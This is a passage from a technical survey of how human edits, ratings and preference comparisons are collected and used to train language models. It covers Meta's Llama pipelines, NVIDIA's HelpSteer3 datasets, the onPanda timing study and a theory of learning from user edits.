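Meta reported no experiment comparing a model trained with the editing fallback to one trained without it. The largest model scored 88.5 percent on BFCL, a test of tool calls, close to the 90.2 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. But it was also trained on a lot of synthetic data, so its score is weak evidence about the fallback's effect.

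According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta changed the pipeline for its next family of models to a light round of SFT, then reinforcement learning on fresh responses, then a light round of DPO. It had found that too much SFT or DPO restricted the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, especially in reasoning, code and mathematics. Meta also removed more than half of the SFT data because Llama models rated it as easy, and removed 95 percent for its largest model.

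The announcement doesn't mention human comparisons, edits or the rule for tools. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material about the models, doesn't report an annotation procedure either. Meta may have dropped the rule or just not described it. But if SFT and DPO played a smaller part, human edits probably mattered less too, because reinforcement learning depends more on scores for the model's own attempts than on corrected text.

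Another Meta project later used a close version of the rule. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training models, starting from Llama 3.1, to play characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one workflow, annotators gently challenged the model to see whether it would stay in character. At each turn they received two responses and marked any that violated the character's description. If both did, the annotators rewrote one to fit the character.

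The conditions were similar to those of tool use. A conversation with a character has many turns, and a response that breaks character stays in the context for every later turn. No program can check whether a reply suits a character such as a sarcastic pirate, but an annotator can see when both replies are wrong and can usually write a better one in a sentence or two.

Over 15 versions of the model, the share of responses that violated instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. Nie and colleagues also changed the training data, reward models and reinforcement learning, and they didn't test the rewriting step separately, so we can't tell how much it contributed. A rule to rewrite only when both responses fail may quickly fall out of use as a model improves. If failures were independent, both responses would have failed in about one turn in 14 at the start and one in 300 at the end, leaving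 annotators almost nothing to rewrite unless they moved on to harder conversations, as Llama 3's annotators did.

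## HelpSteer3: editing only the responses of middling quality

Meta's annotators edited a tool message only when both candidates had major problems. For HelpSteer3, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2025, annotators instead edited responses of middling quality and left the best and the worst alone. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain both the upper and lower limits in *HelpSteer3*, which makes this probably the clearest published threshold for edits. The threshold applies to each response separately, so one answer to a prompt may go to an editor while another doesn't.

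### From ratings to edits

The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and covered general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Two models answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then rated each response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and explained the rating in 50 to 250 words. They could read both responses before settling on either rating, which discouraged harsh ratings for minor faults.

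NVIDIA kept the feedback from the three annotators who agreed most. The researchers had found in an early inspection that an annotator who disagreed with all the others, such as one who rated a response slightly helpful when the other four rated it perfectly helpful, was usually mistaken. They kept feedback from three annotators rather than one because people who give the same rating may notice different faults.

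A separate group of annotators then used this feedback to edit the responses. They did not receive responses that most annotators had rated either perfectly helpful or not helpful, because the former couldn't be meaningfully improved and the latter would need a complete rewrite.

Suppose three models answer the question about the spoons. (NVIDIA used two responses per prompt, but a third shows the whole range.) The ratings below are invented and run from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (perfectly helpful).

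| Response | Ratings | Three kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Both spoons are at room temperature. Metal carries heat away from your hand faster." | 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | No edit |
| B: "Metal conducts heat better than wood, and it is colder to begin with." | 4, 3, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 3 | Edit |
| C: "Wooden spoons are kinder to non-stick pans." | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No edit |

Response B contains a correct idea and a false one, so an editor can keep the first half and replace the second.

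Deciding what to edit this way requires a lot of writing. Each piece of feedback averaged 438 characters, or about 75 words, so three to five annotators wrote 225 to 375 words about a response before anyone decided whether to edit it. The average edited response was only about 300 words long. A developer who needed only the decision could ask for ratings alone, but NVIDIA also used the feedback to guide its editors and to train a model. Wang and colleagues didn't test edits of responses outside the middle band, so their reasons for the limits are plausible but unproven.

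After cleaning, the dataset contained 81,642 responses with feedback, 14,461 edited responses, and 3,274 responses with both a good and a bad edit. The cleaning removed items at several stages, so these counts don't show what share of responses qualified for editing.

A response with a middling rating can still receive a large edit. Edited answers to general, scientific and multilingual prompts stayed within 100 characters of their original length on average. Code responses grew by 782 characters, or about a third, probably because editors added comments, explanations and code for special cases.

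### Editors who ignored the feedback

Early in the project, many editors changed what they personally thought needed changing. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the whole prompt was "Tourism marriage". The model took this to mean a destination wedding and listed eight aspects of one. Two annotators rated the response mostly helpful and a third rated it perfectly helpful. One of them wrote that the bullet point about unique experiences was unnecessary.

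The good edit deleted that bullet point and changed almost nothing else. The bad edit deleted it too, but also removed a point about the local economy, added a sentence about vendors' prices, and ended with a new paragraph on couples who marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

The bad edit counts as bad because it went beyond the feedback, though some readers might prefer it, since the advice about legal marriage is useful. When the researchers inspected cases where editors had disagreed with the feedback, the feedback writers were right much more often. The researchers blame incentives, because editors have to fix any serious fault they admit, while feedback writers don't. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. This fits the researchers' explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

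Dividing the work between two groups therefore removes one reason to overlook faults, but someone has to check that the editors act on what the first group found. NVIDIA had each editor summarize their changes, and a language model compared the summary with each piece of feedback. If the summary didn't address a piece of feedback, NVIDIA dropped it from the training example. Annotators also redid some of the bad edits, which gave NVIDIA good and bad edits of the same response.

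### A model that copied the draft

NVIDIA trained two models on this data, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B. One writes feedback on a response, and the other uses the feedback to edit it. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit model returned about 30 percent of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults, which the human editors had never done.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the SFT loss encouraged copying. The edit model's input includes the draft, and human edits keep much of it. If an edit keeps 270 of 300 tokens, a model that has learned only to copy predicts nine tenths of the target well. Ordinary SFT on edits doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the draft out of the input.

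The researchers stopped the copying by using preference comparisons. They trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or an unchanged draft, with equal numbers of each, and then used that model for reinforcement learning.

### What the trained editor achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the system mainly on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, more than half of them about code. An LLM judge compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins. Wang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has easier questions and corrects for response length. The first drafts in the table came from NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

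| Set-up | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, no editing | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained feedback model; original model edits | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| Original model writes feedback and edits | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Edit model trained without feedback | 84.5 | 67.4 |

On easy questions, every kind of revision helped, and the full system helped least. On hard ones, the edit model trained without feedback did slightly worse than no editing, which suggests that an edit is more useful when the annotators also record why they wanted it. However, the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about plus or minus 1.5 points, so most of the differences between set-ups could be due to chance. Model size also mattered, as feedback and edit models with 8 billion parameters lowered the Arena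 Hard score to 83.9.

The system did better with more computation. The researchers generated eight drafts per prompt, edited each one using 16 pieces of feedback, and had a reward model choose the best result. This scored 91.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 88.5 for choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts, which took a similar amount of computation. Replacing the reward model with a newer one raised the score to 92.7. On March 5, 2025, that was the highest score on the benchmark, ahead of DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4). Newer models have since scored higher than all three.

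A small human evaluation also favoured editing. On 44 prompts, annotators preferred the edited response 16 times, preferred the original 7 times, and rated the two about equal 21 times. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time.

### Comparisons with an option to reject both responses

NVIDIA also collected comparisons of the same responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). Scores of −2 and 2 mean "better", and −1 and 1 mean "slightly better". The scale has no zero, but annotators could choose "Neither response is valid".

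If even one annotator chose that option, NVIDIA removed the sample. Otherwise, it took the three scores closest to each other from the three to five annotators, excluded the sample if those scores differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. The three answers about the spoons can form three pairs, again with invented scores.

| Response 1 | Response 2 | Scores | Three kept | Result |
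|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (partly wrong) | A (correct) | 2, 2, 3, −1 | 2, 2, 3 | 2: A is better |
| A (correct) | C (off topic) | −3, −3, −2 | −3, −3, −2 | −3: A is much better |
| C (off topic) | B (partly wrong) | 3, 2, neither valid | – | Removed |

The last pair produces no comparison, but under NVIDIA's rules response B still goes to an editor, because it is rated on its own quality. Response C is left for someone to rewrite or discard. Under Meta's rule for tools, the annotator would have edited one of the two.

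Every pair that NVIDIA used for reward-model training had three annotators who agreed on the winner. The scale has no zero, so scores that favour different responses are at least 2 apart, which is the largest gap the filter allows. If the three kept scores disagree about the winner, they must therefore all be −1 or 1, and their average rounds to 0. NVIDIA published these ties but left them out of training.

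The published set has 40,476 samples, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This statistic measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. NVIDIA calculated it after removing outliers and the most disputed samples, so it overstates how much the annotators initially agreed.

The reward models trained on this set beat earlier ones by about 10 points on two standard tests. But a reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored only 54.8 percent on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can choose the correct response from a pair. Guessing would score 50. Wang and colleagues think the score was low because the annotators also considered comments and coding style, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. For a developer who wants working programs, running the code probably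 gives better labels.

Both kinds of human data improved Llama 3.3 70B, which initially scored 62.4 on Arena Hard. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the English comparisons raised its score to 87.0, and SFT on responses from the feedback-and-edit system raised it to 88.8. These scores aren't a fair test of comparisons against edits, because the edited responses began as drafts from a stronger model and a reward model had selected the best of them.

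### When annotators disagree about taste

NVIDIA's filter treats a dissenting annotator as a likely source of error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most disagreement reflects real differences between people. The researchers studied HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, and MultiPref, a separate dataset with four annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 24 percent of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39 percent of MultiPref's, even after the researchers set aside pairs in which nobody had more than a slight preference.

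The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find why annotators disagreed, and a pair could have several causes. In HelpSteer2, length contributed to 44 percent of disagreements, formatting to 32 percent, and aesthetic taste and unclear prompts to 22 percent each. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge more or less harshly, contributed to 24 percent. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, so these percentages are approximate.

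In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses several considerations in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Suppose five annotators compare them under NVIDIA's rules and give scores of 2, 2, 3, −2 and −2. The label would use only the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 3, and so record a clear preference for Response 2, although two annotators clearly preferred Response 1. If there were only three annotators and they gave scores of 2, 2 and −2, NVIDIA would exclude the pair.

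In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's researchers say that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. They therefore accept that some disagreement is a matter of taste, and three of them also worked on *Diverging Preferences*. Excluding a pair with large disagreement is reasonable when training a reward model that gives each response a single score, because no single ranking would satisfy everyone. It's harder to justify deleting two votes out of five and treating the rest as agreement.

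Keeping every annotator's vote doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on all the votes instead of only the majority's, and the models still scored one response above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of possible ratings for each response. On HelpSteer2, the best of these ranked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than another pair about 65 percent of the time. The ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance.

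Disagreement between annotators could help a developer decide which kind of label to collect next, if someone first finds out what caused it. If one annotator missed a false claim, an editor can correct the claim. If the prompt has two reasonable readings, someone can write a response that asks which one the user meant. If annotators prefer different lengths, another comparison won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer can either drop the pair or train a model that represents both preferences. Neither NVIDIA nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a rule. A detector that is right 65 percent of the time could help find pairs that need more annotators, but it can't identify the cause of a disagreement, so a person would still have to read the responses.

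## onPanda: timing edits against rankings

Meta made editing optional for its image data because it slowed annotators down, but didn't publish how long editing or ranking took. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed both in a small experiment on image descriptions. The researchers built one of the three tools they compared, an annotation program also called onPanda, and most of them work at StepFun, the company behind Step 3.5 Flash.

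### Three ways to finish the same prompt

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, generated the responses. For manual editing, the annotator revised one response in a text box until it was good enough for SFT. For ranking, the annotator put four responses in order and recorded whether the best was good enough for SFT unedited. The researchers set up both tasks in POTATO and Argilla, two widely used annotation platforms.

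With onPanda, the annotator reads the response only as far as the first unsuitable token. The program lists the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point, and the annotator clicks one or types something else. The program then deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the response is acceptable. In one example, the annotator replaced "triangles" with "shapes" from the list in a description of some geometric figures. Further on, none of the candidates was right, so the annotator typed "trapezoid".

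Three annotators worked on 21 prompts, which the researchers divided into three groups of seven. Each annotator used a different method for each group, and the assignments rotated so that every method covered all 21 prompts and nobody labelled the same prompt twice. This arrangement, called a Latin square, stops one method from benefiting by getting the easiest prompts or the fastest annotator. All three methods started from the same first response. The annotators practised with each tool beforehand, and none had helped develop onPanda.

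| | Manual editing | Ranking four responses | onPanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 681 s | 336 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 711 s | 685 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with a usable SFT response | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Mean time per usable response | 711 s | 1,307 s | 516 s |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 0.95 | 6.00 | 7.43 |
| Perplexity under the model | 1.596 | 1.161 | 1.181 |

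Ranking took half as long as editing by the median, but was only 4 percent faster by the mean because a few difficult prompts took annotators a very long time to rank. A developer pays for those prompts too, so the mean is the better guide to cost. onPanda's advantage over manual editing is also smaller by the mean, at 27 percent rather than 52 percent.

Yang and colleagues attribute part of onPanda's advantage to how it handles repeated errors. If a description calls a dog a fox in the first sentence, it will probably do so again later. An editor has to find and fix every mention, but with onPanda the annotator corrects the first and the model usually writes the rest to match.

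### When ranking stops being faster

Editing produced a usable response for every prompt because annotators kept working until they had one. Ranking can't improve a response, so it produced nothing usable for SFT on 10 of the 21 prompts. If $T$ is the mean time per prompt and $s$ the share of prompts with a usable response, each usable response takes

$$\frac{T}{s}$$

Ranking took nearly 22 minutes per usable response (684.5 seconds divided by 11/21), and editing took just under 12 minutes. Both methods took about four hours in total, but editing produced 21 usable responses and ranking produced 11.

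Ranking is the faster source of SFT responses only if

$$s>\frac{T_{\text{rank}}}{T_{\text{edit}}}=\frac{684.5}{711.1}\approx 0.96$$

At these speeds, ranking would need to find a usable response for about 96 percent of prompts to match editing. Using median times would lower that threshold to 49 percent and make ranking appear to take slightly less time per usable response than editing, but medians leave out the effect of the slow prompts. Ranking would be slower than onPanda even if every prompt yielded a usable response, because it took longer per prompt.

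With only 21 prompts, the true usable share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 72 percent. Even at 72 percent, ranking would take about 950 seconds per usable response. The mean times are also uncertain, and the researchers didn't publish how much the times varied.

Annotators may also have applied a lower standard when ranking. When editing, they accepted only one of the 21 first drafts unchanged. If each response had an independent 1 in 21 chance of being good enough, at least one of four would pass on about 18 percent of prompts, far below the observed 52 percent. Annotators who can only accept or reject a response may let through small faults that they would fix if they could edit. The gap could also be due to chance, since the sample is so small, but if the standards did differ, the comparison makes ranking look better than it should.

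Ranking two responses instead of four would save reading time but lower the chance of finding a usable one. If ranking two takes half as long, and each response has the same independent chance of being usable, then finding a usable response on 52 percent of prompts with four implies finding one on 31 percent with two. Each usable response would then take about 1,100 seconds.

A developer could also rank first and edit only when nothing passes, much as Meta did for tool use. With the study's averages, this would take 684.5 seconds plus 10/21 of 711.1, or about 1,020 seconds per prompt, which is slower than editing from the start. The true figure is probably higher, since the prompts that fail are likely to be the hardest to edit. Discarding those prompts would save time but leave the SFT data short of difficult examples, a shortage that harmed Llama 3's performance on code.

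If the developer wants comparisons, ranking is faster than manual editing. Ranking gave six pairs per prompt, or one every 114 seconds, while manual editing gave one about every 750 seconds. However, the six pairs come from only four responses, so they contain less information than six independent comparisons. onPanda produced a pair every 69 seconds by matching accepted responses with the versions that annotators had corrected.

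### Marking faults without rewriting them

Annotators spend much of a comparison reading, so asking them for more detail may add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers based on a source document. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, they took 455 seconds, or 9 percent longer. The researchers left out unusually long times, which might include breaks, so these averages aren't directly comparable with onPanda's.

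A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. This produced 1,303 pairs of successive versions, while ordinary comparisons produced 277 pairs. In evaluations by human judges, the model trained on the successive versions had an Elo score of 1,634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons had 1,465. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 73 percent, but its confidence interval ran from 4 to 247 points. The first model had also received SFT on the finished rewrites, so the pairs may not account for the whole gain.

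Marking errors can be much quicker than correcting them by hand. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), a study of machine translation, correcting a translation took an average of 42 seconds longer than marking its errors. With marking, though, the quality of the final text depends on whether a model can correct the marked errors.

Measured times could also help decide which responses to send to an editor at all. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, derive a rule for finding as many responses in need of correction as possible within a fixed budget. Let $\eta(z)$ be the probability that the editor would change response $z$, and $c(z)$ the cost of having the editor inspect it. The best policy sends the response when

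$$\eta(z)>\alpha+\beta\,c(z)$$

The constant $\alpha$ limits the share of inspections that end without a change, and $\beta$ reflects how tight the budget is. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.03 per minute, a response that takes 5 minutes to inspect goes to the editor only if the probability of a change is above 0.35, and one that takes 12 minutes only if the probability is above 0.56. The rule helps little when almost every draft needs work, as in the onPanda experiment. It would help more in StepFun's production work on images, where annotators made no correction to 49 percent of the responses they accepted.

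### How far an edit moves from the model

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

The exponent is the SFT loss per token. The perplexity would be 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5.

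To get a baseline, Yang and colleagues sampled four new responses to each prompt from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and measured their perplexity under the same model. The average was 1.171, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.85. Manually edited responses averaged 1.596, or a typical probability of about 0.63. The perplexity of responses from ranking and onPanda was within 1 percent of the baseline, a smaller difference than between repeated samples for the same prompt.

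A few unexpected words can raise a response's perplexity considerably. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens in an average response with tokens that the model gave a probability of 0.05, the perplexity rises from 1.171 to about 1.56, even if the other tokens keep their original probabilities. In practice, some of those probabilities will also fall, because the model wrote the rest of the draft to follow the original words. onPanda avoids this problem by having the model write a new continuation after each correction. In StepFun's production data, the model generated 97.0 percent of the tokens in accepted responses, while annotators selected 2.1 percent from the list and typed 0.9 percent.

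Training on text far from a model's own distribution may damage its other skills. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new reasoning problems using two sets of solutions. GPT-4o wrote one set, which had high perplexity under the original model. A version of Qwen that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning wrote the other, which had low perplexity. The model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 80.6 to 64.4 after training on GPT-4o's solutions, but only to 80.0 after training on Qwen's. Qwen's solutions also led to a better score on the new problems, 53.4 compared with 45.0.

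Those results don't show how much harm a human edit would do, since an edit usually keeps more of the model's own writing than a GPT-4o solution does. Low perplexity also isn't a goal in itself. Ranking had the lowest perplexity in the onPanda study because annotators changed nothing, but it left almost half of the prompts without a usable response. When a model doesn't know a fact, the correct words may be improbable but it still needs to learn them, so the only improbable words worth avoiding are those that just reflect an editor's style.

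### How much the quality results can support

GPT-5.5 compared the three methods' final responses to each prompt in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders because judges can favour whichever response comes first. onPanda's responses won 66.7 percent of their comparisons, the manually edited ones 54.8 percent, and the top-ranked ones 28.6 percent.

These rates combine results against two opponents, one of which was often a response that the annotator had already declared unusable. onPanda's rate is equivalent to 28 wins in 42 comparisons. Given the three totals, it could have won anywhere from 7 to 19 of its 21 direct comparisons with manual editing, so the published rates don't establish whether GPT-5.5 chose onPanda or manual editing more often in those comparisons.

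GPT-5.5's biases may have affected the result. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that LLM judges scored low-perplexity text more highly than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. That could have put the manual edits at a disadvantage if they also had high perplexity under GPT-5.5. The effect may be small, though. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences and differences in perplexity when the answers were in different languages. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 multimodal models all favoured their own image captions, but GPT-5.5 had written none of the responses in the onPanda study.

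People compared onPanda's responses with manually edited ones and preferred onPanda's in 54.8 percent of pairs. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of pairs. The percentage would fit 23 out of 42, and with a sample that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 69 percent. The two methods may therefore produce equally good responses, but either could have a moderate advantage.

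### Other tasks and other annotators

The times may not hold for other work. In production, the median onPanda session took 1.65 minutes for images, 1.93 for audio and 31 for agents that use tools. Medians are again a poor basis for a budget, since dividing the total hours recorded for images by the number of sessions gives a mean of 8.3 minutes, five times the median.

Annotators also differ over where a response first goes wrong. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues collected four onPanda annotations of the same first response to each of the 21 prompts. Pairs of annotators made their first correction at the same position in 31 percent of cases, and within four tokens of each other in 44 percent. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but a prompt's annotation time and final response could still depend heavily on who labelled it. In the timing experiment, only one person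 applied each method to each prompt.

All three annotators were StepFun employees, and Yang and colleagues configured the two competing platforms themselves. They compared complete workflows, so a better editing interface might have narrowed onPanda's lead. Token-level correction also depends on errors being rare. If the model goes wrong in every sentence, the annotator has to stop it every few words.

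Yang and colleagues did not train a model on the responses from the experiment, so it is untested whether the lower perplexity would improve training. Any benefit would also shrink as the model changed, as the benefit of on-policy comparisons does.

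## User edits as supervision, preference and cost at once

Unlike the onPanda annotators, who edited responses as part of an experiment, people who use a writing assistant edit its drafts because they need the finished text. By logging the drafts and edits, the developer gets training data without paying annotators. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) study how to learn from such a log and point out that a single edit provides a target to imitate, a preference and a cost.

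### One edited email

Suppose Sam asks an assistant to tell a manager, Dana, that a report will arrive late, on Friday. The assistant drafts: "Hi Dana, the report will be late. I'll send it on Friday. Cheers, Sam". Sam changes this to: "Dear Dana, the report will be two days late. I'll send it on Friday. Kind regards, Sam".

The cost is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Sam made five whole-word changes, one for "Dear", two for "two days" and two for "Kind regards". The draft has 14 words, so the cost is about 0.36 per word.

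| Signal | What the edit provides | How the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The edited email | SFT raises the email's probability |
| Preference | The edited email beats the draft | DPO raises the edited email's probability relative to the draft's |
| Cost | 5 changes, or 0.36 per word | A second model learns to predict the cost of a draft, and reinforcement learning lowers the predicted cost |

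Meta had already used edits as preferences when it ranked Llama 3's edited responses above the originals. Using edits as a cost is less familiar. The cost rates only the draft, and it measures the size of a change rather than its importance, so correcting "Friday" to "Monday" would have a cost of one, while the new sign-off has a cost of two.

If Sam had sent the draft unchanged, SFT would have used it as a target and the cost would have been zero. DPO would have had no training signal, because the two responses in the pair would have been identical.

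### What the theory assumes about users

For a context $x$, which includes the prompt and anything else the assistant can read, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes a draft $y$. The user turns it into $y'$ with probability $q(y'\mid x,y)$. Let $c(x,y)$ be the average cost of editing draft $y$. Training looks for the model that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

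This is the usual penalized objective with a cost in place of a reward. Its exact solution, $\pi_\star$, gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$, so it favours responses that users would hardly change.

Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about users. One is a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

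If $\pi_\star$ gives a formal email a probability of 0.6 and an informal one 0.2, users must turn the informal email into the formal one three times as often as the reverse. This condition is demanding because users must sometimes make good responses worse. Someone who always replaces "Hi" with "Dear" and never does the opposite would violate it.

The other assumption is that the user will turn any draft into the best response for that context with probability at least $\gamma(x)$. A user with $\gamma=0.8$ usually produces the best response in one edit, while a user with $\gamma=0.1$ may only improve the draft a little.

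Together, these assumptions imply that editing moves responses towards $\pi_\star$. Let $D$ be the average total variation distance between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\star$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no responses in common. If $\gamma$ is the same for every context, editing multiplies this distance by at most $1-\gamma$. If $D=0.5$, the distance after editing is at most 0.1 when $\gamma=0.8$ and at most 0.45 when $\gamma=0.1$.

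The balance equation also justifies using DPO, which normally assumes that both responses come from a model. In a log of edits, one comes from the model and the other from the user. A pair can arise because the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the other way round. Comparing the probabilities of these two histories gives

$$P(y'\succ y\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

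This is the Bradley-Terry model, with lower cost in the role of higher reward.

### How much data each signal needs

The bounds concern a model's shortfall, the difference between the penalized objective's value for that model and its value for $\pi_\star$. Let $n$ be the number of edits, $\varepsilon$ the shortfall the developer will accept, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of models that training could produce. The theory assumes that this number is finite and that $\pi_\star$ is one of these models. The sign $\gtrsim$ omits constants, including the largest possible cost.

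For SFT,

$$\text{shortfall}\le\varepsilon+O\big(\min(\eta D,\;\bar\eta\sqrt{D})\big)\quad\text{when}\quad n\gtrsim\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$\eta=1-\min_x\gamma(x)$ depends on the context where users edit least effectively, while $\bar\eta=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(1-\gamma(x))^2]}$ averages over contexts. More data reduces $\varepsilon$ but not the other term. With unlimited edits, SFT trains the model to write what users write after editing the reference model's drafts, including any flaws they leave uncorrected. SFT is therefore a good choice when users finish their edits or when the drafts are already close to ideal.

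For DPO,

$$\text{shortfall}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{when}\quad n\gtrsim\frac{C^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{s^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is large if a model can fit the logged pairs well and still be badly wrong about the responses it will write itself. $s$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the range of reward gaps that the models allow. The slope falls from 0.25 when two responses are equally good to 0.0066 at a gap of 5, which multiplies the data requirement by about 1,400. When one response almost always wins, the pairs contain little information about how much better it is.

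The paper's summary of this theorem has $C$ where the full proof gives $C^2$, so it understates how much data is needed when coverage is poor. At $C=10$, the proof requires 100 times as much data as at $C=1$, rather than the 10 times the summary implies.

The DPO bound contains no $\gamma$, which led Misra and colleagues to describe DPO as more robust than SFT to users who make partial edits. However, one step of the proof treats each edited response in the log as a fresh sample from $\pi_\star$, which doesn't follow from the assumptions. Under the balance equation, this is true only if what the user writes doesn't depend on the draft, so it fails when a user changes a greeting and keeps the rest. Measuring coverage on the real pairs would repair the proof, but $C$ would then depend on how people edit. The theory therefore doesn't establish that DPO is immune to partial edits.

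For learning from cost,

$$\text{shortfall}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{when}\quad n\gtrsim\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)+A\,d\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad A=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The full theorem adds a factor of $\log n$. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of cost functions under consideration, and $d$ is its eluder dimension, which measures how many drafts the developer may have to observe before the remaining costs become predictable. $A$ is large when the reference model rarely writes the responses that $\pi_\star$ writes often. Suppose $\pi_\star$ writes formally 95 percent of the time. $A$ is about 1.8 if the reference model does so 50 percent of the time, and about 18 if it does so only 5 percent of the time.

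This bound doesn't require the balance equation. Learning from cost should work best when the cost follows a simple rule, such as a fixed penalty for each missing element, and the reference model already writes some good drafts. But the proof assumes that training uses the highest plausible cost for every draft, to avoid favouring drafts whose estimated cost is too low. Calculating this is impractical for language models, and the researchers never ran this method.

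All three results are upper bounds, so a smaller one doesn't prove that a method will need less data.

### Combining the signals

Since a developer seldom knows $\gamma$, $C$ or $A$, Misra and colleagues propose two ways to avoid depending on one signal. One, early ensembling, trains a single model on the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the SFT loss. Llama 3's developers used the same combination with $\lambda = 0.2$.

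Late ensembling trains several models and decides between them during use:

1. Train separate models on the same log with SFT, with DPO and with the combined loss. (The full procedure adds a fourth, trained on cost.)
2. Use each model once and record how much the user edits its response.
3. In every later round $t$, calculate a score for each model from its total cost so far, $K$, and the number of times it has written a response, $N$:

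$$\frac{K}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

4. Let the model with the lowest score write the response, then add the new edit cost to its total.

The subtracted term gives models with few trials another chance. Suppose that, by round 100, the combined model has averaged 60 changes per response over 60 responses, the SFT model 80 over 25, and the DPO model 90 over 14. With $\alpha=150$, the value the researchers used, their scores are about 18, 16 and 4. The DPO model has the lowest score, so it writes the next response even though its average is poor, because 14 trials are weak evidence.

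The score doesn't depend on the prompt. If the SFT model were better at formal emails and the DPO model at casual ones, the procedure would still choose whichever had the lower average cost.

### Tests with simulated users

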